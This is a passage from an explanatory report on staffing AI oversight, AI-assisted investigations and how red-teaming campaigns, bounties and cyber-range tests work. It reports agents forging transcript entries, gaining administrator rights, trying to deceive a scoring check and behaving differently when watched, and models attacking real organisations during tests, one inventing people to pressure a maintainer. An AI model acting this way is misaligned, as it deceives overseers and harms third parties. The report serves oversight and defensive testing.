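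Evaluators also need to take care with small samples. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 (30 per cent) had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent, but with so few cases the true share could easily be between about 17 and 48 per cent. Wijk and colleagues gave the raw count, so readers can work out this range, which they could not do from the percentage alone.

Investigations need engineers to turn raw records into something people can study. The message board arrived as 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Engineers had to reassemble these into just over 70,000 messages and files, because counting entries would have overstated the traffic about seventeenfold. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators built a method to estimate them and checked it against exact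 times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Finding causes takes even more engineering. METR would like investigators to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That requires people who can train a large model as well as question one.

A security specialist asks whether the records are genuine. Some agents had learned to fake entries in their own transcripts to make it look as if they had run a different command. The investigators found fakes in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, and all the fakes were small and easy to spot. By the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but couldn't rule it out. Without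 security skills, they might have assumed the logs were complete and genuine.

Knowledge of the hazard helps an evaluator interpret failure as well as success. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. These impossible tasks drove many agents to look for ways to cheat. An evaluator who knew nothing about hacking might blame an agent's failure on lack of skill when the task was impossible.

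Testing for other hazards requires different specialists. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Judging whether such instructions would work requires a microbiologist. Without one, testers would count a convincing but useless recipe as a dangerous result. In mental health, a clinician might notice that a chatbot's kind, fluent replies agree with a user's delusions.

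The investigators had no chance to use organisational audit skills. Several researchers told them that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. An organisational auditor would ask who at OpenAI knew this in May, whom they told and whether anyone acted, because otherwise people can mistake a management failure for a quirk of the model.

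That detail about May came out in conversation. A researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases. With only the transcripts, the investigators could easily have concluded that the agents had started cooperating on their own. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He is exaggerating, but a good interviewer can quickly find out which documents to read.

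### Models that notice the examiner

All seven skills become harder to use when a model can recognise a test. In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment that changed who the user appeared to be but kept the tasks the same. The differences were small on average, Krywko reports, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. This is a problem for embedded evaluators, who may look exactly like lab employees to a model.

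Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so evaluators have lost the easiest way to catch a model changing its behaviour depending on who is watching. They now have to compare its behaviour under different conditions, and detecting small differences takes a lot of data. To tell a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent from one of 3 per cent with the usual degree of confidence, an evaluator needs about 3,800 runs under each condition. With 100 runs of each, she would probably see no clear difference and might wrongly report that the model behaves the same in both.

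Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal a new problem before it happens. Both are right, so evaluators need people who can build realistic tests as well as people who can read logs.

A further complication is that a model may be wrong about how it is being tested, as the agents in the Hugging Face case were. They had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks within hours. They didn't simply submit the answers, because they believed the scoring program would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had used the wrong method. Much of their most alarming behaviour was an attempt to deceive this check, which OpenAI had never switched on, as far as the investigators could tell. An evaluator who knew only how the test really worked would have struggled to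 explain that behaviour.

### A large profession with few of the right people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) estimated that 12,500 people worked in AI assurance in Britain and counted 524 companies in the market. Employers still reported trouble finding staff with the full range of skills, from machine learning to law, governance and technical standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train their own AI auditors because relevant courses are expensive and of little practical use.

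If one in a hundred of those 12,500 people could examine a frontier model, they could fill the 20-person teams costed earlier at five developers, with 25 people left over. The shortage is therefore of relevant skills rather than people. Most assurance work deals with more ordinary questions, such as whether a lender's software treats applicants fairly or whether a company has suitable policies for using AI. The people who do this work could help a good deal with organisational audit and interviewing, and some know statistics well. But few have trained a very large model or tried to draw out the abilities of an unreleased one.

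An oversight body also cannot make up for a missing skill with more of another. Chiodo argues that an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. This holds for the main specialisms, since hiring more governance experts would not give the body anyone who can inspect a training run. But a copy of the whole development team would be unaffordable, and one good engineer can probably cover several roles.

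The bodies that examine frontier models are small. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CAISI has less than a third of the institute's total staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office must also promote AI. The embedded teams from the non-profits METR and Apollo Research have only six people each.

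Transformer points out that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This fits the difference in size between the two bodies, but it is weak evidence about skill, because CAISI may have reported flaws privately and its attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 was first-rate. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment research at OpenAI.

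Oversight bodies struggle to hire and keep staff partly because AI companies pay more. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told Congress that the people CAISI needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In 2025 the UK institute advertised senior research posts at up to £145,000 a year, which is very high for the British civil service. Anthropic was advertising research posts at more than $300,000, before any shares. Some people will accept lower pay because they care about the work, but an oversight body that relies on this will lose many of them when they need more money, for example to buy a house.

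### Borrowing, hiring and training examiners

Consortia are the quickest way to fill skill gaps, since each member brings a skill it already has. For their second assurance level, Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire subcontractors for subjects such as security and biosafety and take responsibility for the whole audit. Charnock and colleagues also expect embedded teams to need several organisations as the work broadens. But consortia require coordination and give more outsiders access to a developer's secrets. Specialists may also miss faults that span several subjects. The Hugging Face attack arose from broken test questions, a shared package store and models trained to cooperate, and three subcontractors could each have judged one of these minor.

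Secondment means borrowing someone from another employer for a fixed time. CAISI's parent agency offers guest-researcher arrangements, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and Kratsios wants talented people to come for "tours of duty". Secondment makes the pay gap easier to accept, because a researcher gives up a high salary for only a year or two. But she may leave just as she becomes useful. If her permanent employer is a developer, she will also be examining either her own company or a rival whose secrets would be valuable to her employer. Universities are a safer source, though their researchers are less likely to have worked on frontier training runs.

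Evaluators can also hire developers' staff outright, as the UK institute has done, with a cooling-off period before these hires examine a former employer or join a company they have examined. A long period protects independence but wastes knowledge, because after two years away an engineer may never have seen the methods she is supposed to check. One compromise is to let her examine other companies immediately, since much of what she knows about training models applies to them too.

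Without an agreed rule on past employment at AI developers, officials can decide who is acceptable on political grounds. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI. It did so after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His past job may have been a reasonable concern, but a published cooling-off rule would have settled it before he started. Other researchers at AI developers now have to consider whether they too would be removed soon after moving into government.

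People can grow too close to a company without having worked for it. Chiodo warns that embedded auditors who go to staff drinks on Friday nights will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Rotating them between companies would help, but it would mean losing what each had learned about one company's systems.

Training is the only one of these remedies that adds to the total supply, and it is slow. The British government plans a framework of the skills that assurance workers need, which should at least help course designers. Practical experience is harder to provide than teaching in subjects such as statistics, because trainees need access to a training run to learn how to inspect one, and developers already limit access for experienced evaluators. Supervising beginners also takes time from the few people who can do assessments. Trainees could practise on smaller open models, but they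 would not experience the scale or internal politics of a frontier company.

### AI agents as assistants

The remaining remedy is to have AI read the evidence. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case contained about as much text as 10,000 novels, according to Semafor. Three people who each read a novel a day would need nine years to finish. The investigators instead ran agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied free.

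The AI assistants were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to follow and often buried the most important findings. Even so, Wijk and colleagues said that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

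A subtler problem was that the assistants tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-looking description. The assistant that wrote this up didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second assistant to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Having a second copy of the same model review the first copy's work adds very little if both have the same bias.

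About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was also under investigation. The investigators never caught an assistant lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. A model from another developer would have been a more trustworthy assistant, but using one might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open model running on OpenAI's own machines could avoid this, if it were good enough.

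Better tools will reduce some of these errors. The AI Security Institute has released Transect, free software that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators could also plant known incidents in the files and count how many the assistants find, or have people reread a random sample. Both checks take human time, so although AI lets a small team cover far more evidence, the team still needs experts. Those experts may even need to be more skilled than before, since a beginner is unlikely to notice when a confidently worded summary is wrong.

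### Public bodies or private firms

Governments could employ these experts themselves or supervise private organisations that do. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine other settings to see which arrangement suits advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the audits most critical to safety, especially those that examine a model's internals, because the risks are large, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could audit security and company governance and run tests that need only a model's answers, since other industries already have markets for much of this work. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff, as in nuclear safety.

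American practice has since gone nearly the other way. Private non-profits are inspecting checkpoints and training records at OpenAI, while the government's own centre, CAISI, has lost leaders and influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the model offline, but that the findings apparently had little effect on the decision. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments.

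The centre has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Burke (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reports that it still has no permanent leader and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior people there. Critics told Burke that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. That is possible, but a body that may not publish can't show the public whether anyone has interfered with its work.

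This experience strengthens the case Brundage and colleagues make for private expertise. They don't want oversight to depend entirely on governments having enough skill, staff and agility. Several private organisations are also harder for one administration to silence. But in the same paper they give government a large role. They call for a body to audit the auditors, using government-approved standards, and expect that the highest level of assurance will probably need state involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. A biologist at a non-profit, for example, may never learn what an intelligence agency knows about a particular weapon.

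Because CAISI is weak, advocates of public capacity want a stronger institution. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government lacks the resources and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) urges Washington to start rebuilding its expertise now. A draft bill in Congress would combine public and private capacity by having the centre license and oversee private organisations that audit models.

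Even that arrangement requires expertise in government. An official who can't tell good elicitation from bad will license whichever auditor writes the most polished application. A public body needs some people with each of the seven skills, so that it can repeat part of the private auditors' work and catch poor reports, but it doesn't need enough to do every assessment itself. Britain's institute is probably large enough to do this for a few developers. It has no regulatory powers, but it works closely with other parts of government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI would need more staff, a leader who can expect to stay, and renewed permission to publish.

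## How red-teaming is organised in practice

State institutes and private evaluators both do a lot of red-teaming, which armies developed long before AI. In the 19th century, Prussian officers trained on war games with blue pieces for one army and red for the other. American planners kept the colours during the Cold War and gave the red side to people who had to think like Soviet commanders and try the moves their own side hoped the enemy wouldn't make.

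Computer security borrowed the idea in the 1970s, when the US Air Force set "tiger teams" to break into its own machines. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a few dozen National Security Agency staff played hostile hackers and got deep into Pentagon networks using publicly available tools. A security red team has a perimeter (the list of machines it may attack) and a goal whose success is easy to verify, such as copying a particular file.

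An AI red team often can't list every way to attack a system, because a chatbot accepts any request in any language. People may also disagree about what counts as a failure. A correct answer about how much of a painkiller is fatal helps a nurse but endangers a suicidal teenager. Testers may therefore have to work out what they are looking for as they test. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, extended the term "red-teaming" to cover discriminatory answers, unforeseen behaviour and misuse as well as security holes. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) accept the term as a loose label for many useful activities, but they warn that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", precautions that look reassuring and achieve little.

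### One campaign from start to finish

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, the model that gave ChatGPT its fluent speaking voice, are old but unusually well documented. More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries took part between March and June 2024, according to the model's system card, a safety report published that August. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) explains the method behind this and similar campaigns. OpenAI staff wrote the paper, so it gives the organiser's account.

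A campaign starts with a threat model, a statement of who might do what harm to whom. OpenAI's teams set the first priorities because they have seen early test results and know which abilities to expect. For GPT-4 they chose subjects such as the natural sciences, hacking and power-seeking. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, they were more concerned with misinformation and bias. Outside testers can add subjects later, but a risk that nobody at the company has thought of will be tested only if a tester strays from the plan.

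OpenAI also chooses the testers, looking for specialist knowledge and a mix of languages, ages and regions. The mix matters because a joke that seems harmless in California may be incitement elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers get early access to a product, which may give them an advantage over rivals in their own research or business.

The company then decides which version of the model to give testers. A version without safeguards lets them see what the model can do, but not what customers will encounter. Testing the finished product gives a more accurate picture of customers' experience but leaves less time to fix problems. OpenAI dealt with this by testing GPT-4o in four rounds. Ten people tried early checkpoints, 30 tried a version with some safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two rounds, ending with the phone app that customers would use.

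Containment comes next, which means preventing the test from harming anyone outside it. For a chatbot in 2024, this mostly meant stopping the spread of dangerous answers and of methods that got round the safeguards. An AI agent with its own computer also needs limits on which other machines it can reach. Whoever builds the test environment normally sets these limits, and by 2026 that was often a contractor.

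Testers have the most freedom during the attack sessions. OpenAI gives them open-ended instructions to discover new risks and a fixed list of scenarios to check known ones. Developers can also automate attacks, using one model to write the prompts and another to grade the replies. The two approaches work well together because people are better at finding new weaknesses, while programs are better at testing many variations of them. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used testers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more, and then used an automatic grader to check whether the system handled them properly. Longer conversations are harder to automate. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests based on single prompts may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

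Each tester records the exchange, categorises it, rates how serious it is and may explain the rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the reply broke an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. In one case, testers found that GPT-4o sometimes answered, unprompted, in an imitation of the user's own voice. Customers would have found this unpleasant, and fraudsters could use a tool that clones voices. OpenAI trained the model to keep to its preset voices and built a detector for lapses. OpenAI says the detector caught every meaningful lapse in its internal tests.

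The company therefore judged the fault, repaired it and checked the repair. Even outsiders with much better access may not get to test repairs. After METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The two groups said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

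The company usually controls publication as well. A system card may describe the testers' backgrounds and include a few of their findings, which the company selects. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and METR and Redwood could not disclose where.

Invited red-teamers mainly control how they attack. This division of labour is sensible for finding and fixing faults before a launch, but however aggressively a team tests, it isn't acting as an oversight body if it reports only to the developer.

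### Six ways to assemble a red team

Invited experts are one option among several, and developers tend to combine them.

| Form | Documented programme | Scale | Who sets the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Microsoft, to January 2025 | More than 100 products | The company |
| Invited experts | OpenAI's GPT-4o campaign, 2024 | More than 100 testers, four rounds | The company, with testers' suggestions |
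| State institute | UK tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | The institute, within an agreement |
| Paid bounty | Anthropic's safeguard bounty, 2024 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | The company |
| Open competition | Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025 | About 2,000 people, 1.8 million attacks | The organiser and sponsors |
| Public event | DEF CON hacking convention, 2023 | 2,244 people, eight models | The organisers |

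An in-house team can start earliest and see the most. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's team attacks complete products, including the models inside them, as a real intruder would. In one product, the team found an outdated video-processing component, an ordinary software flaw that questioning the model would not have revealed. Google (2026) also reports red-teaming both its models and its products. The drawback, as with any first-party assessment, is that the team's employer decides what to do with unfavourable findings.

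State institutes can draw on classified information and don't depend on developers for business. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards and a version of the model that would answer dangerous questions, and says that some of the institute's reports led to engineering fixes. The American arrangements are less settled. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing before release. Within a week it had removed the details from its website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models'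 hacking powers* (2026).

AISI also sets models to attack simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. Strictly, this is evaluation rather than red-teaming, because the model is the attacker and the result measures its ability, but the same teams often do both. Ranges quickly become too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI built harder ones, and by December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest, Zero Energy, in every completed run (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). A typical run by the newer model cost only $168 in computing. The expensive part is building the range, which required help from a security company, SpecterOps, and a review by Britain's National Cyber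 Security Centre (NCSC).

A bounty programme has to define the result it will pay for. Anthropic's 2024 programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a protected model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Invited participants spent 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 the company opened a newer version of the protected model to the public for a week, with eight questions. Four of the 339 participants got it to answer all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two trials aren't directly comparable, because the first version was so strict that it also refused many harmless questions.

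Competitions are better for comparing models, since everyone attacks the same targets under the same rules. In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan, a security firm in Pittsburgh, opened 22 AI agents to public attack with the support of AISI and several developers. Contestants got the agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times. At DEF CON in August 2023, people queued for a 50-minute turn at a laptop, which was long enough for a newcomer to find a biased or false answer but too short for a sustained attack. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the event, published the results the following year, by which time the companies had replaced several of the models. The event still showed that people without technical training could do some of this work.

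### When a test reaches real systems

Containment had been a routine step in testing, but in 2026 it made the news. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of containment through a previously unknown flaw. In several other cases, the agents didn't need to break out because they already had internet access.

Four of the developers concerned had used the same contractor, Irregular, a Tel Aviv company formerly called Pattern Labs. It builds simulated networks and tests how well unreleased models can attack them. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million.

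Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after learning of the Hugging Face attack, the company reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7, unable to reach the simulated company, attacked the real one. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real machines. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

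Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Both statements should have been true, and the models mostly interpreted what they found as part of a simulation. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system was real but continued anyway. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern in this but cautions that it comes from three unplanned incidents rather than an experiment.

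OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August, and Meta confirmed one involving its Muse Spark model two days later. Google said nothing until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google had seen no need for an announcement because Gemini had stopped before doing further damage, which meant the safety checks had worked. That reading is generous, since the model guessed a password and used it. Irregular says it told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, so Google's silence may not have left anyone else in danger, but it left the public with an incomplete count of cases for seven weeks.

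AISI's incident was different because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so that they could download the tools a human attacker would use. It was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

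Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21 per cent) contained such an action, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate of misbehaviour. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, which led the agent to think it could succeed only by exceeding its instructions. These setup errors can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their instructions in some runs where they had everything they needed.

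### Who was responsible, and what changed

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement that Willison quotes from CNN. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributes the duplicated name to human error and says it made the internet available unintentionally. A source told Axios, however, that the access was meant to make the tests realistic, but that the developers and the tester had not fully agreed on how to run them (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). Both accounts may be true if the developers thought they had ordered a sealed environment while Irregular thought it had agreed to provide an open one.

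Anthropic spoke of a misunderstanding and said it would make repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That was gracious, but also nearly accurate. Irregular ran the environment and should have known what it was connected to. Anthropic had removed the usual safeguards and given the models a false description of their surroundings, and it could have tested the connection before starting. For about three months, neither company read the records closely enough to notice the problem. Irregular's typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations can't have helped, although Irregular doesn't offer that as an excuse.

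Outside experts disagreed about how much anyone could have foreseen. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that blocking the internet was among "basic control measures", while Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, thought that even a tester who followed every best practice would probably need new ones. Mittelsteadt's criticism fits Irregular's open connection better, while Fredrikson's view fits AISI, which had followed common practice. AISI had no contractor to blame, and admitted that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and been too slow to reconsider as models improved. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta which internal standards governed the isolation of such tests, and any of these organisations might have struggled to answer that in June.

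Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. It plans to check fictional names again before each run, agree each set-up with the customer in writing, and have people review more of the records. Reviewing the records is hard because ordinary security software looks for signs of an attack, and the records of a hacking test consist almost entirely of such signs. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps.

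Anthropic promised more monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. It also suggested that a prompt that clearly stated which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude away from the internet. Even if so, a prompt is a weak barrier. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents few permissions, using credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

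AISI noticed its own incident only when general security software flagged unusual outgoing data, three days after the first action. It then stopped every run within an hour. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing at the end of September, after tightening internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and changing how it designed them (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Mistakes in setting up a range are still hard to avoid. In the Zero Energy tests, a router configuration error that affected only the simulation gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

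Safer tests may also be less informative. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. One compromise is to copy the software tools and reference pages an agent is likely to need onto a closed network. Preparing this takes time, so developers who want results in three days would have to wait longer.

### Pay, secrecy and disturbing material

Red-teamers' working conditions depend heavily on how they are hired. Staff at Microsoft or AISI have salaries and colleagues. OpenAI pays members of the outside expert network it set up in 2023 by the project, and some may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI warns them that their work will often be subject to a non-disclosure agreement or stay confidential indefinitely, so a specialist can spend weeks on a model and have no work to show a future employer.

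Bounty hunters and contestants run a greater risk of working unpaid. Anthropic's public trial in February 2025 paid $55,000 for an estimated 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour on average, but four people shared the money and the other 335 got nothing. Gray Swan's contest offered $171,800 in prizes, or roughly ten cents for each attack. This is very cheap testing for the companies, though many contestants enjoy the puzzle and would do it anyway.

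On 26 November 2024 a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, posted a working link to it online in protest. They said hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company that controlled what they could share. OpenAI cut off access within hours and said that taking part was voluntary. Five days earlier, Ahmad and colleagues had listed fair compensation among red-teamers' needs.

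They also list mental health support and informed consent, because red-teamers have to imagine cruel or violent requests and then read the replies. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about members of marginalised groups, who may be asked to spend the day prompting a model to produce abuse of people like themselves. Microsoft's team recommends letting testers stop when they need to.

Red-teaming may be harder on contractors than on employees. In June 2026, WIRED reported that contractors for Meta had posed as children and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI about suicide, sex, drugs and eating disorders (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). Such testing is necessary, and people who can write like an unhappy 14-year-old will do it better than a script. But the work is grim to do all day, and a contractor who asks for a break may worry about getting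 the next assignment. Automated attacks can spare people some of this work, as long as people don't then have to grade all the results.

### Legal protection for testers

Researchers whom the company has not invited may break its rules by testing its models. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws in their models. A researcher who tried to get a model to give dangerous advice, so that she could report the flaw, could lose her account or be sued. Some researchers therefore avoid these subjects, and the flaws they would have found are never made public.

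Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would commit a company not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue them could still stop their testing by suspending their accounts.

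Companies can fairly object that criminals would also claim to be researchers, and that the two look alike in the records. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Vetting would exclude some talented amateurs, while appeals come after the research has been harmed. A company could reasonably offer vetting for tests involving weapons and appeals for everything else.

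American law gives red-teamers limited help. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research as hacking, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers tests for bias or harmful advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI red-teaming, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms and account bans rather than from copyright law.

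*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes at every major developer with legal protection for those who use them, and a shared centre to distribute reports. Software companies have long had similar arrangements, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the company time, often 90 days, before publishing. A shared centre is more necessary for AI than for ordinary software because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. If the finder tells only one developer, the others remain exposed, but publishing the flaw also helps attackers.

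The Irregular incidents show that testers need such a channel too. A fault in one environment affected four developers, who learned of it through Anthropic's review of its own records, months after the first break-in. Irregular now calls for clearer ways for organisations to share information, including an agreed procedure for handing over transcripts.

Those incidents also expose a gap in the safe-harbour proposals. A developer can promise not to sue the people who test its model, but it can't make that promise on behalf of a stranger whose database the model enters. Criminal hacking laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when an agent goes somewhere its operators never meant it to go. A civil negligence claim looks more plausible, and the victim could bring it against either the developer or the contractor. The contract between those two could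 set out who must tell the victim and who pays for the damage, and could require both to check that the network is closed before the test starts.

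## What a red-team result can and cannot show

By hijacking ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, CAISI proved that it could be done. If its staff had tried for a month and failed, they would have shown only that one team, using its own methods, had not succeeded in that time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming that looks for examples of bad behaviour as a type of "existence proof". One genuine example proves that a system can fail in a particular way. Enough attempts without one can limit how often the failure plausibly occurs, but they cannot prove that it is impossible.

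### What 300 clean attempts allow

Suppose testers attack a model 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)^300. For p = 1 per cent this is about 5 per cent, and for any larger p it is smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Statisticians call the shortcut for this limit the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of attempts when all of them failed, here 3/300.

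The true rate may be far below this limit of 1 per cent, or zero. But if people made a million such attempts a day on a popular product, a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 successes a day. To lower the limit to one success a day, the testers would need 3 million attempts without a success.

The rule works only if the attempts are independent and comparable. Attempts are independent if the result of one has no bearing on the next, so 200 rewordings of one idea count for little more than one attempt. AISI's hacking tests in July 2026 weren't independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Attempts are comparable if they are equally likely to succeed and resemble what the system will face in use. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them breaks this condition.

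A clean result may also come from a faulty test. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attempts by AI models to break into a system with known weaknesses. The testing program did not retry when Claude's servers were overloaded, so it recorded a lower completion rate than Claude would otherwise have achieved. In a test of an unfamiliar system, evaluators could mistake failures like these for good security.

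The choice of method can matter just as much. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) compared seven set-ups of an automated attacker, which differed in their instructions, time limits, guardrails and ways of keeping track of the target's state. One set-up produced six verified attacks, and the others produced none. A team that used only one of those others could have reported finding no verified attacks.

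### Attackers who learn

Real attackers break the assumptions on purpose. They drop methods that fail, refine those that nearly work and copy one another.

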